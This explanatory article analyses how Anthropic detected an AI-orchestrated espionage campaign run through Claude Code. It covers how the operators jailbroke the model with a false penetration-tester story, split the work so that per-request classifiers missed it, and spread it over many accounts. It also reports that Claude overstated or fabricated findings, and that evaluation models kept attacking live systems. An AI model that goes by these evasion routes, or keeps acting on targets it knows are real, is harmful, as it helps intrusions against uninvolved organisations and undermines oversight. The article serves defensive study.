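# How Anthropic detected the 2025 AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign, and what it could not see

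## What happened in the campaign, and which part of it passed through Anthropic's systems?

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, discovered that a group of hackers was using its programming assistant, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. The company made the case public on 13 November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a "handful" of confirmed intrusions. It names no victims. In a shorter announcement under the same title, Anthropic expressed high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which it labelled GTG-1002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's internal designation for an actor it has observed abusing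 AI.

This account of the campaign is Anthropic's own. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques, identifies about two dozen of them in the operation, but its *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* builds on Anthropic's report and adds no independent evidence.

Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention. In a case Anthropic found in June 2025, a person still directed the intrusions closely with the model's help, whereas GTG-1002 let the model do most of the hacking. By the time it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic was finding the same approach among every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

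When attackers use a model, their instructions and its answers pass through the systems of the provider, the company that runs the model on its computers and serves it to customers. The attackers' own software, their tools and the victims' networks are outside those systems.

### Six phases and a few approvals

The operators wrote software, which Anthropic calls an attack framework, that handed tasks to several instances of Claude, tracked progress and combined the results. Anthropic divides the work into six phases.

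In the first phase, people chose a target and entered it into their system. They got past the training that makes Claude refuse harmful work by posing as employees of a security firm conducting defensive tests. In the second phase, reconnaissance, Claude worked on several targets at once, cataloguing their systems, examining how users log in and looking for weak points. In one of the successful intrusions, it mapped the victim's internal network and picked out the databases.

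In the third phase, Claude looked for exploitable flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested whether the code worked. The process then paused until a human operator had reviewed the findings and approved the move to active exploitation. In Anthropic's example of this sequence, Claude's work took one to four hours and the operator's took two to ten minutes.

In the fourth phase, Claude collected credentials such as passwords and certificates from inside the network and tried them on other machines there, which security specialists call lateral movement. People again had to authorise the use of the stolen credentials and access to particularly sensitive systems. In the fifth, Claude queried databases, extracted records and sorted them by their value to an intelligence service. In Anthropic's example, Claude spent two to six hours copying password data and creating a hidden account for later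 access, and an operator then spent five to twenty minutes approving what to take out. The sixth phase, documentation, ran throughout the campaign. Claude wrote structured files on the services, credentials and data it had found, so that work could resume after an interruption or pass to another operator. Anthropic has some evidence that the group then handed its access to other teams.

In all, Anthropic puts the human interventions at perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

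The company also estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, leaving 10 to 20 percent of the total effort to people. It based this on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but published no formula. Measured by clock time alone, the human share in the two worked examples is between about 1 and 14 percent, depending on which ends of the ranges one combines. A larger problem is that people built the framework and chose the targets, and this work may have left no trace in Anthropic's records. Somebody also had to check the results, because Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated them, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work. The estimate probably describes the work inside the Claude sessions fairly well, but it is less reliable as a measure of the labour in the whole operation.

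### Claude Code, tool calls and MCP

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, when a developer puts it in a loop with tools and feeds it the result of each step. Claude Code is a program that runs such a loop, typically on the user's own computer. In the standard example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent fixes failing software tests by running them, reading the errors, searching the source files, editing them and running the tests again. Claude Code can do whatever its user could do from the command line, which made it useful to the attackers even though it is a programming assistant. It can also start subagents, which are further instances of the model that each work on one part of the job and return a summary.

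The model outputs a tool call, a structured request with the name of a tool and some arguments. Other software, not the model, carries out the call. In the weather example in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model outputs the tool's name and a city, and the customer's program fetches the weather and sends the answer back to the model in a second request.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to such tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2025), the June 2025 specification, distinguishes hosts, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, here Claude Code. A server is a program that offers tools. The host opens one client for each server, and the client is in effect a dedicated connection to that server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the client can get a list of available tools from the server and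 call one by name. The server may run on the same machine as the host or on a remote one.

GTG-1002 used several specialised MCP servers. Anthropic says these connected Claude to dedicated machines where it could run commands, to an automated browser, and to programs for analysing code and testing for flaws. The underlying tools were mostly ordinary open-source security software, and the group focused its own development on connecting them.

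### One request, out and back

On any working day, a system administrator might ask Claude Code to list the services running on one server.

The framework writes the task and passes it to Claude Code, all on machines that the operators control. Anthropic has received nothing at this point. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a kit that lets customers' software drive Claude Code this way, but the company has not said whether GTG-1002 used it.

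Claude Code then sends a request to Anthropic's API, the interface through which a customer's software reaches the model. The request contains the standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the new task. The August 2025 version of Anthropic's *Data usage*, from a month before the detection, states that the program runs locally and sends all user prompts and model outputs over the network. The user can switch off a separate stream of operational metrics, which contains no code or file paths, but not the prompts, because the model needs them to answer.

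Anthropic also receives account data with the text. A direct API request must include a key that Anthropic uses to authenticate the customer's account, and Anthropic can record when each request arrives and how large it is. A business can also use an optional field to enter a code for the individual user behind a request. Anthropic may use that code to help detect abuse, and Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* explains that it lets the company pinpoint violations more precisely. But the customer fills in the field, so it is of very little use when the customer is the attacker.

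The model's answer is a call to the scanning tool, with the server's address as an argument. Anthropic's computers generate this answer, so the company has all of it, including the address.

Anthropic cannot directly observe the next step, in which Claude Code passes the call to an MCP server and the tool behind it contacts the victim's machine. The traffic between the tool and that machine never passes through Anthropic's systems. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that Claude does not receive the implementation of a customer's tool. Claude receives the description the customer wrote and the result the customer returned. A tool with a bland name and description could therefore do more than Anthropic can tell from the call. A few tools, including web search, are exceptions because Anthropic runs them on its own servers. Anthropic's documentation from November 2025 made the same distinction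 between client and server tools.

Finally the list of services comes back to Claude Code, which puts it into the next request so that the model can continue. The interface keeps no memory between requests. As Anthropic's *Working with messages* explains, the customer's software sends the full conversation history every time. Anthropic thus receives the original task, the tool call and the result, and receives them again at the following step. (When a conversation grows very long, Claude Code replaces the older parts with a summary, but by then the originals have already gone through.)

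The provider gets a nearly complete transcript of what the model received and produced within a session, but it sees less of how sessions connect. A new session starts with an empty history, and a subagent usually does too. In GTG-1002's case, the framework stored the state of the attack, moved the attack from phase to phase and merged results across sessions. Anthropic could have all of this text and still not know how the sessions were connected, unless it worked that out from account data, timing and content.

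Anthropic's two accounts differ slightly on who divided up the work, which affects how much of the plan passed through its servers. According to the announcement, the attackers broke the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks and withheld the full context from Claude. According to the full report, the framework used Claude itself to split complex attacks into tasks for subagents. If the report is right, at least one instance of Claude must have handled something closer to the whole plan, and that conversation also passed through Anthropic's servers. The accounts may both be true if people concealed the purpose and Claude divided up a large but apparently legitimate assignment, but the published material does not settle the question.

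Claude could only analyse stolen data that reached it, so any records it sorted by intelligence value must have passed through Anthropic's systems. Anthropic reported that far more data went into the model than text came out, and took the imbalance as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen information. MITRE classifies part of the campaign as exfiltration over a web service, with Claude as the service. But a tool can also save a file directly to the operators' disk, in which case Anthropic receives only whatever a later step reads back into the model.

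Anthropic has published no session logs. The division below is an inference from the documented data flow, applied to the six phases.

| Phase | Reaches Anthropic | Stays with the operators or the victims |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Target selection | The target's name, once a task contains it; the operators' claim to be a security firm | The reasons for choosing the target; the framework's code |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Scanning commands and the results that the tools return | The network traffic between tool and target |
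| 3. Vulnerability discovery | Exploit code that Claude writes; test results; an instruction to proceed, if it goes through Claude | The operator's review and any discussion around it |
| 4. Credentials and lateral movement | Credentials that appear in commands or results; the reported outcome of each login | The victim's own login records |
| 5. Data collection | Records that Claude reads in order to sort them | Files that a tool saves directly; whatever the group later does with them |
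| 6. Documentation and handoff | The text that Claude writes into the files | The assembled archive; the teams that take over the access |

How long Anthropic keeps its records of Claude Code sessions depends on the account. Under the current version of Anthropic's *Data usage*, it retains business customers' data for 30 days by default. It retains individual subscribers' data for five years if they let Anthropic train on it and 30 days if they don't. Some large customers can arrange zero data retention, under which Anthropic does not store prompts and outputs after processing. Claude Code also saves a transcript on the user's machine for 30 days unless the user changes the setting. Anthropic has not disclosed what kind of accounts GTG-1002 held.

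### Classifiers, bans and investigators

Receiving all this text did not ensure that Anthropic would notice an attack in it. A month before the detection, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) described how the company monitors its traffic, and three parts of that system matter for this case.

Classifiers are automated systems that score requests, answers or conversations for signs of prohibited use. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models that it has prompted or specially trained to recognise particular violations in real time, and it can run several at once. When one flags a conversation, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's answer away from harm or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) without costing too much or getting in the way of harmless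 customers.

Anthropic looks at patterns of violations and can warn a customer or close the account. It also tries to block people from opening accounts fraudulently. It sometimes makes mistakes, and for the second half of 2025 it counted about 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for bans of all kinds. Banning an account stops the operators from using Claude through it, but doesn't affect a hidden login they have already created in a victim's network.

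The Threat Intelligence team investigates the most severe misuse, including patterns that the automated systems might miss. It compares an account's behaviour with typical usage, matches internal records against outside reports of attacks, and follows the forums and messaging channels where attackers talk. The team can spend days on one actor, whereas a classifier has to act during a conversation.

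The GTG-1002 investigation lasted ten days. The team mapped the operation, using Claude to analyse the large volume of data. Meanwhile, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It later improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Anthropic says it detected the attack because it was sustained, but has not disclosed whether a classifier or an investigator noticed it first.

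## Why did the attackers' requests look like ordinary security testing?

Companies routinely pay specialists to break into their networks. In a penetration test, the testers look for weak points, try to exploit them and report how far they got, so that the client can fix the problems before a criminal finds them. Until somebody steals something, a tester and an intruder do much the same work. GTG-1002's operators took advantage of this overlap by giving Claude a false reason for the work and using a framework to assign the work in pieces.

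### A false purpose and a divided task

The operators misled Claude about what the work was for, though Anthropic's accounts differ on how. According to its full report, they posed as employees of security firms, while according to the announcement, they told Claude that it worked for one. They may have done both. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, gave the Wall Street Journal the full report's version, which Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* relays. Anthropic wants Claude to help security professionals, so Claude can't refuse everything that resembles hacking. It has to judge the user's intent, often from little more than the user's own account.

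Dividing the work, which researchers call task decomposition, weakens a different safeguard, the screening of individual requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) describes harmful tasks that an attacker can split into permissible subtasks that harmless users also request. The attacker submits them separately and combines the answers. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that the attacker then doesn't need to trick the model, because every input is harmless. Even a model with perfect judgement would answer. A classifier that scores one request at a time has the same problem, because no single request contains the evidence of harm. For *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of the problem in agents, researchers showed each subtask to safety models without the parent task or the neighbouring subtasks, to check that it looked benign.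 Detecting a divided attack therefore takes a monitor that combines evidence from many requests.

Unlike the pieces of work described in these papers, GTG-1002's did not all look harmless. If they had, the operators would not have needed a cover story. Some pieces, such as writing code to exploit a flaw in a particular organisation's server, presumably looked like hacking however small they were, and the operators used the story to explain them. Dividing the work probably also protected the story, because an instance of Claude working on one target had no reason to question why a single security firm was testing some thirty organisations in several countries.

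Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, testified before two House subcommittees in December 2025. In his prepared statement, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he said that the group falsely claimed to be doing defensive testing "in some instances". After convincing the models, the group spread the work over many accounts, and separate instances of the models carried out parts of the attacks on different targets. Some sessions may therefore have contained the false claim and others only a technical task.

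### Three requests, two readings

Suppose that over a week someone asks Claude Code for three things, all concerning the same company's network.

| Request | In an authorised test | In an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| List the services running on the company's servers | The tester is looking for outdated software that the company forgot about | The intruder is looking for a way in |
| Check whether a known password also works on other machines | The tester shows the client how much damage one leaked password could do | The intruder moves deeper into the network |
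| Summarise what a database contains | The tester documents how sensitive the exposed records are | The intruder decides which records to steal |

A legitimate tester and an attacker could send identically worded requests and get the same results from their tools. The difference is whether the target company agreed to the work, and neither Claude nor Anthropic is a party to any such agreement. A user can claim to have permission or paste in a signed letter, but an attacker can write a letter too, and Claude can't call the company to check. Anthropic's account records don't help much either. They identify Anthropic's customer, who may be a real security firm, a fake one or someone using a stolen account, but they contain nothing about the customer's own clients.

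Consent to a security test also has limits. The security company Sophos points out in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that an agent with permission to attack its owner's systems may go on to attack the owner's suppliers, who never gave permission. Similarly, a valid agreement for the scan in the first row of the table might not cover the database in the last row.

Requests can provide evidence that a target did not agree to be tested more easily than they can prove that it did. If the same user scans a bank, a chemical manufacturer and a government ministry in one afternoon, or wants a complete copy of the customer records when a few lines would have shown that they were exposed, legitimate testing becomes a much less likely explanation. But this evidence usually builds up over several requests, which may be spread over several accounts.

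Requests to find vulnerabilities are dual-use, because people who defend networks make them all the time and attackers can make them too. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* describes the provider's choice: refusing a request may harm an honest user, and granting it may give an attacker a necessary piece of the operation. At the House hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that any request to find vulnerabilities should raise an instant flag, because the person may have a nefarious purpose. Flagging every such request would probably bring in a great many administrators and testers, and somebody would still have to find out which of them had permission. Anthropic now sends some higher-risk requests through a programme that verifies defenders, so whether to trust the requester is decided outside the conversation.

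### The same tools as everyone else

The group's choice of software made its requests look even more ordinary. It relied on open-source tools, mostly network scanners, password crackers and programs for exploiting databases or analysing compiled code. Legitimate defenders use many of the same tools, according to Graham's statement. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) adds that the group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a free operating system that includes many such tools and is popular with professional testers.

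Investigators can often recognise an established group by its malware, because a program that a group wrote for itself has peculiarities that turn up again in its next attack. GTG-1002 left little such evidence. Its most distinctive software, the framework, stayed outside Anthropic's systems. Claude wrote exploits inside those systems, but penetration testers also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is real. Graham said the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques.

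The number of techniques the group used was not unusual either. Guru and colleagues, all at Anthropic, compared 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 received the highest possible risk score, yet it used 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors, and several low-risk actors used more. Guru and colleagues found that the group differed in how it chained its techniques together with an AI agent, which someone reading one request at a time would not have seen.

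Using common tools hid the attackers less well from their victims than from Anthropic. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), thought the operational impact should be close to zero because existing detections work on open-source tools. He has a point, since a company's own security software can recognise the traffic of a well-known scanner, and the company knows whether it has hired anyone to run one. Still, a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and Anthropic's report gives no information on whether any victim noticed before Anthropic contacted them.

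### Did the operators trick Claude?

Anthropic's announcement calls the deception a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safety training, and describes it as "effectively tricking" Claude. On this view, Claude lacked the context to detect the deception.

In the early phases, the attackers' requests could plausibly have passed for ordinary security testing. A Claude instance that received a server address, a request to scan it and a statement that the scan was part of a defensive test had little reason to refuse. If Claude had refused on that evidence, it would also have had to refuse many honest testers.

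This explanation is harder to accept for the later phases. The hidden account and the copied password data have some parallel in real tests, since testers may plant an account or copy a few records to show a client that an intruder could. But testers have no obvious reason to rank a company's secrets by their worth to a spy, as Claude did. "Intelligence value" is Anthropic's phrase, though, and the operators may have used a blander one. The full report's worked example also lists sorting by "sensitivity and utility", and a genuine tester could plausibly ask for a summary by sensitivity.

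The files in which Claude documented the attack are another reason to doubt that it lacked context. Anthropic writes that Claude maintained its operational context across sessions over several days, and any instance that read or wrote such a file saw far more than an isolated task. The file would not have shown whether the target had consented, since a report on an authorised test covers the same topics, but it could have shown how much data was leaving the network.

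According to Graham, Claude asked for the approvals that the operators gave during the operation. A client might give such approvals in a real test, and within the session an attacker's approval could look the same as a client's.

Anthropic said in its announcement that recent models can understand context. A reader commenting under Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025) replied that a model that understood context would have known it was being used to break the law. The commenter confuses being able to interpret information with having it. A competent human tester can also be deceived about who the client is. The objection is much stronger for sessions in which the stolen records were visible to the model.

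Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, doubts that attackers can get AI models to do things that nobody else can. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes him asking why the models give these attackers what they want 90 percent of the time. If he took that number from Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of the work, he misread it, because a model could refuse half of all requests and still do most of the work that got done. But his underlying question is fair, and Anthropic has not published a refusal rate for the campaign that would answer it.

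### When the target turns out to be real

Some later accidents give a rough idea of how Claude models behave when evidence contradicts what they were told. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found six, across three incidents, in which Claude had affected real organisations. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. The instructions explicitly said that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the test environments connected (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

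According to Sophos, the three models involved reacted differently. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, realised that it had reached live systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 realised that it was on the open internet, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The newest, an internal model, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

These cases weaken the assumption that a model will refuse if it has enough context. Opus 4.7 recognised the crucial fact but did not change course, while Mythos 5 kept acting on the original story despite what it had found. Either could have happened in a GTG-1002 session once the model could see the stolen data. The comparison is limited because there were only six runs, they used newer models, and the false information came from the company's own instructions. GTG-1002 also used a public product, whereas Axios notes that Anthropic ran these evaluations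 without the extra safeguards it puts on its public models. The company says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

Whether Claude should have refused depends on the stage of the attack. Refusing ordinary scans that came with a plausible explanation would have been a poor rule. But Claude should at least have stopped once a session contained bulk records from a live company and a request to sort them by value, and by Anthropic's account some sessions reached that point. Claiming to be a tester does little to justify such a request, because a test rarely requires it.

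The published record doesn't show whether "tricked" is the right word. Anthropic reports that the operators lied about their purpose and that Claude carried out the work, but not what information any particular instance had at the time. An instance that sorted stolen records may have seen no sign of where they came from, noticed the signs and explained them away, or noticed them and carried on regardless. Only the first two would count as deception, and the second would also be a failure of judgement. Telling these cases apart would require the prompts, tool results and Claude's replies from those sessions, none of which Anthropic has released.

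## Which signals exposed the campaign, and do they single out dangerous accounts?

In its full report, Anthropic explains how it noticed the attack in half a sentence: "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". By then, the cover story had hidden the operators for long enough to get their campaign under way. The company has not disclosed the first alert, any classifier score or any threshold that the group crossed.

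Speed got more attention than persistence. In his opening statement at the House hearing, Representative Josh Brecheen spoke of attacks "at speeds faster than a human could replicate", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's transcript. Anthropic's report discusses speed as evidence of how the group worked, but does not state that speed led to the discovery.

### The trigger and the later inferences

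"Sustained" describes a series of requests, so Anthropic probably noticed something that built up over time, though the word alone doesn't show what it was. The classifiers may have flagged many requests weakly until an account stood out, or an investigator may have seen that an account behaved unlike a typical customer's. The attack may also have gone on for so long that one request eventually looked bad enough by itself.

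It matters which of these happened. If the classifiers had been flagging requests all along, they could partly recognise the attack despite the cover story, and a lower threshold might have caught it sooner. If unusual usage exposed the group, a less active attacker with the same aims might have gone unnoticed. If one careless request exposed it, Anthropic was partly lucky.

Anthropic writes in its announcement that it detected "suspicious activity" in mid-September and later determined through an investigation that it was an espionage campaign. This suggests that the first signal prompted the investigation but did not identify the activity as espionage.

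The full report also mentions the operation's tempo, the volume of requests, the patterns of activity, and the imbalance between large data inputs and small text outputs. Anthropic uses these to work out how much of an already identified attack the model had carried out, not to explain what exposed the group. It argues, for instance, that the tempo proves the group was running an autonomous model and not just asking it for help.

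One of these patterns may also have raised the first alarm. The published material gives no reason to prefer volume to the other possibilities, although the word is close in meaning to "sustained".

In his oral testimony at the hearing, Logan Graham said that the group invested significant resources and used sophisticated network infrastructure to get around Anthropic's safeguards and detection before the company caught it. Presumably some of Anthropic's checks depend on where a customer's connection comes from, and these are less useful against a group that can disguise it. Graham did not name the check that exposed the group.

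### The corrected request rate

The announcement originally put the peak of the attack at thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this on 14 November 2025, one day after publication, to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The full report gives a rate of "multiple operations per second" but does not define an operation.

The original figure was too high by a factor of several hundred, perhaps a thousand. At 1,000 requests per second, an attacker would send 3.6 million requests in an hour, compared with 10,800 at three per second. The higher rate would have been a strong signal by itself, because very few customers could use that many requests. The lower rate is fairly ordinary. A software company could produce 2.5 requests per second on a normal afternoon if ten programmers each ran one instance of Claude that made a request every four seconds, which is a plausible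 pace for an agent with quick tools and short answers.

GTG-1002 also spread its work over many accounts, so the rate on any one of them may have been lower than the total. Anthropic does not say whether its figure describes a single account or the whole campaign. It also gives no time period for the "thousands of requests". The full report calls the rate sustained, but at 2.5 requests per second, 5,000 requests take only about 33 minutes.

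The announcement still describes the speed as impossible for human hackers to match, and the full report's summary still refers to "physically impossible request rates". Both descriptions are true of a person at a keyboard. But for detection, it is more useful to compare the rate with that of other customers' software, and the corrected rate looks much less remarkable by that comparison.

### The same traffic from an honest customer

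A programmer might ask Claude Code to move a large, old application to a newer version of its programming language. The agent may work for hours, start subagents for different parts of the code, and keep notes so it can continue the next day. It occasionally stops to wait for the programmer's approval.

Nearly everything Anthropic reports about the rhythm of GTG-1002's activity would also fit this job. During the campaign, Claude kept its context over several days, worked on separate tasks in parallel, and ran for hours between short human approvals. The announcement describes agents that can run for long periods as valuable for everyday work. Anthropic may mean something more specific by "activity patterns", such as the same sequence of steps recurring from one target to the next, but a firm that maintains computer systems for thirty clients would also repeat its steps.

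The imbalance between input and output sounds more incriminating, because it suggests someone feeding stolen files into the model. Yet agents produce it whatever they are working on, because the customer's software resends the whole conversation with every request. Suppose that each step adds *a* tokens to the conversation and that the model itself writes *w* of them. The first request contains about *a* tokens, the second 2*a*, and the *n*th *na*. After *n* steps the model has received *an*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens and written *wn*, so the ratio of input to output is

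*a*(*n* + 1) / 2*w*.

An agent fixing a bug in 50 steps might add 2,000 tokens to the conversation at each step, including 200 it writes itself. If the whole conversation counts as input at every step, the agent receives 2.55 million tokens and writes 10,000, a ratio of 255 to 1. This ratio grows with the length of the session, whether the agent is fixing a bug or breaking into a network. Counting each piece of text only once lowers the ratio to about 9 to 1, so input still far exceeds output. Anthropic has not explained which way it counted.

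Anthropic's investigators used Claude to study the campaign and must have produced a similar imbalance in token counts. Someone looking only at those counts might have had trouble telling the investigators from the attackers.

These measures can separate automated use from a person typing. A provider might reasonably use them as an inexpensive first pass to choose which accounts to examine more closely. How well this works depends on how many ordinary customers run agents at the same pace, and Anthropic has published no figures on that. To tell whether an automated account is dangerous, a person or another system has to examine what the agent is doing, for example whether it is reading the customer's own code or another company's personnel records.

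### 832 banned accounts

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues released a study of 832 accounts, the largest published body of evidence on what dangerous accounts do. Anthropic had found these accounts through its automated safeguards and its Threat Intelligence team's investigations. The researchers included only some of the accounts Anthropic banned for such activity during the year studied, choosing those for which they had enough detail to identify which attack techniques the users had wanted help with.

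The researchers summarized what each account's user had done, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. A tactic is what an attacker wants to achieve at some stage, such as obtaining credentials, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The study's 13,873 observations cover all 14 tactics and 482 techniques, counting subtypes.

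Most of this activity was preparation. Claude helped 560 of the accounts, or 67 percent, develop malware, and helped about 65 percent disguise files or code so that security software would not recognise them. Far fewer used it inside a network they had already broken into. 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it for lateral movement, which GTG-1002 did in the fourth phase of its attacks.

To compare the accounts, Guru and colleagues gave each one an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) between 0 and 100. The score is the sum of three components.

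| Component | Points | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of the actor's intent, technical sophistication, threat-intelligence signals, and attempts to evade detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How much the model can help with the requested harm, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 0–30 | Scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers, and investigators' assessment of the actual or potential consequences |

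"Vulnerability" has an unusual meaning here. It refers to what the model contributes, and not to a flaw in the victim's software.

Security specialists traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any of them is missing. Guru and colleagues deliberately add them. In one of their examples, a user clearly means harm and develops working malware with Claude, but Anthropic has found no victim. If this user gets 30 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and none for impact, multiplication gives zero and addition gives 55. In another example, an inexperienced user with no bad intent accidentally builds an exploit that can spread by itself. Anthropic would still want to know about this.

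Addition is a sensible choice for a company deciding which cases deserve attention, but it limits what the score can show. An ARiES score measures how concerning a case of misuse is, and the researchers state that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. A behaviour that correlates with high scores therefore may not correlate with successful break-ins.

### Why counting techniques did not work

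Among the banned accounts, the number of techniques was a poor guide to how dangerous an account was. Its correlation with the risk score was 0.27, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two have in common, about 7 percent.

The median account used 16 techniques. GTG-1002, which had the maximum score of 100, used 30, spread over 13 of the 14 tactics. But a rule that flagged every account with 30 or more techniques would also have flagged less dangerous accounts.

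Technique counts hardly depended on skill either. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a companion post to the study, the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Claude can supply the knowledge a beginner lacks, so a long list of techniques no longer shows that the user is an expert. The median count was also 16 in both halves of the year, while the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33 to 56 percent.

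Looking for rare techniques would not have helped much more. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the median malware technique that attackers used AI for already appeared in 55 known pieces of malware, and fewer than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Verizon's median of 15 techniques per actor is close to the 16 in Anthropic's study, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Anthropic supplied 11 months of the same data.

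The count also varies by source. MITRE ATT&CK lists 26 techniques and subtypes for the campaign, close to 30, but its list omits three techniques that Guru and colleagues name as partial signs of how autonomously the group's AI worked: logging in to other machines over a remote connection, exploiting services on those machines, and packaging the collected data for removal. Somebody who coded the attack from the public report alone would have missed the techniques that the company, with its own records, found most telling.

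### Techniques in a chain

Counting the techniques used in an attack does not show their order, whether they were used against the same victim, or whether one step used the result of another.

Two imaginary users might both get a count of three. One spends a month asking Claude to write a network scanner, a program that steals passwords and a script that logs in to remote machines, perhaps to sell them. The other has Claude scan a company's network, take a password from a server it finds there and use the password to log in to the next server. But in the second case, the server's address and the password each appear in the result of one tool call and then in the instructions for the next. A provider that has the transcript can see these repetitions, which show that an attack is advancing against a real network.

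GTG-1002 belonged to the second kind. Guru and colleagues report that Claude got in through a flaw in a public web server, collected keys and access tokens from internal systems, and used them to move through the victim's cloud environment. It adapted when it encountered systems it had not anticipated. It then compressed tens of thousands of proprietary records for removal, although a person directed the final download. Very little of this would stand out in a list of techniques, because each technique is common. The attack was dangerous because each step made the next one possible and Claude could take most of them without waiting for a human.

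The researchers call this orchestration and think it will become more important for telling attackers apart. But ATT&CK has no entry for an AI agent that chains the stages of an attack together, so none of the 13,873 observations records it. Guru and colleagues compared the number of techniques with the risk scores across all 832 accounts. They did not do the same for orchestration, which they describe in one prominent case. Their explanation of why GTG-1002 stood out is convincing, but the study does not measure how well orchestration would pick out other attackers.

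A test by the consulting firm Booz Allen gives some outside evidence that the software around a model matters a great deal. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the firm scored 18 models on their ability to attack a network. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, with 13 points. When Booz Allen connected it to an attack harness, which links a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task, it rivalled Anthropic's much stronger Mythos, closing a gap of 67 points.

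That test concerns what an attacker can achieve, not what a provider can detect. Booz Allen had a legitimate reason to build its harness, but its traffic would presumably have shown the same chain of scanning, break-in and lateral movement as a real attack. A provider that flagged all orchestrated hacking would also flag this sort of research.

### Lateral movement as a warning sign

Guru and colleagues write that lateral movement predicted a high score far better than any other technique in the study. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts.

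Lateral movement is probably informative because someone who moves from one machine to another has usually already broken into a network, whereas people write malware for many reasons and may never use it. Other techniques from this stage, such as stealing stored credentials, were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group. Disguising malicious code was widespread among both dangerous and less dangerous accounts.

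Still, a gap of 9.6 points on a scale of 100 is modest. The imaginary malware author with no known victims scored 55, almost as much as the average account in the lateral-movement group. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring itself, because lateral movement is among the activities that the researchers give the highest risk weight. The published description is too brief to tell how much of the gap this explains.

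The number of high-risk accounts also seems to have been tiny. Security writer Juan Carlos Munera went through Verizon's full report, and his *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that less than 1 percent of the 793 actors in the earlier version of the data were rated high or critical. That is seven at most, and in a group of seven, one account changes any percentage by 14 points. If the final study's top group was about as small, its list of what the most dangerous accounts have in common is based on a handful of cases, including GTG-1002.

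Anthropic thinks this signal is already weakening. In the second half of the study period, the use of Claude to look for accounts inside compromised networks rose by 8.9 percent, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6 percent. As more attackers use Claude inside victims' networks, activity there will be less useful for distinguishing the worst of them from the rest. The company expects the software that attackers build around the model to remain a better signal for longer. But if low-skilled attackers can get such software cheaply, or have Claude write it for them, that signal could weaken too.

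### Banned accounts and everyone else

These comparisons are all between banned accounts, but a provider looking for the next GTG-1002 has to pick out the attacker from among all its customers, including professional penetration testers.

The study's most serious limitation for judging detection is that it has no comparison group of legitimate accounts. Lateral movement, for example, appeared in 6.5 percent of the banned accounts, but no figures for legitimate users are public. If it also appeared in a hypothetical 6.5 percent of professional testers' accounts, finding it would not help the provider distinguish a tester from an attacker. If it appeared in a hypothetical 0.1 percent of ordinary programmers' accounts, it would be 65 times as common among the banned accounts and would deserve immediate attention. Testers move through networks as part of their job, so lateral movement probably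 separates attackers from programmers quite well but from testers rather badly, and GTG-1002 claimed to be a group of testers.

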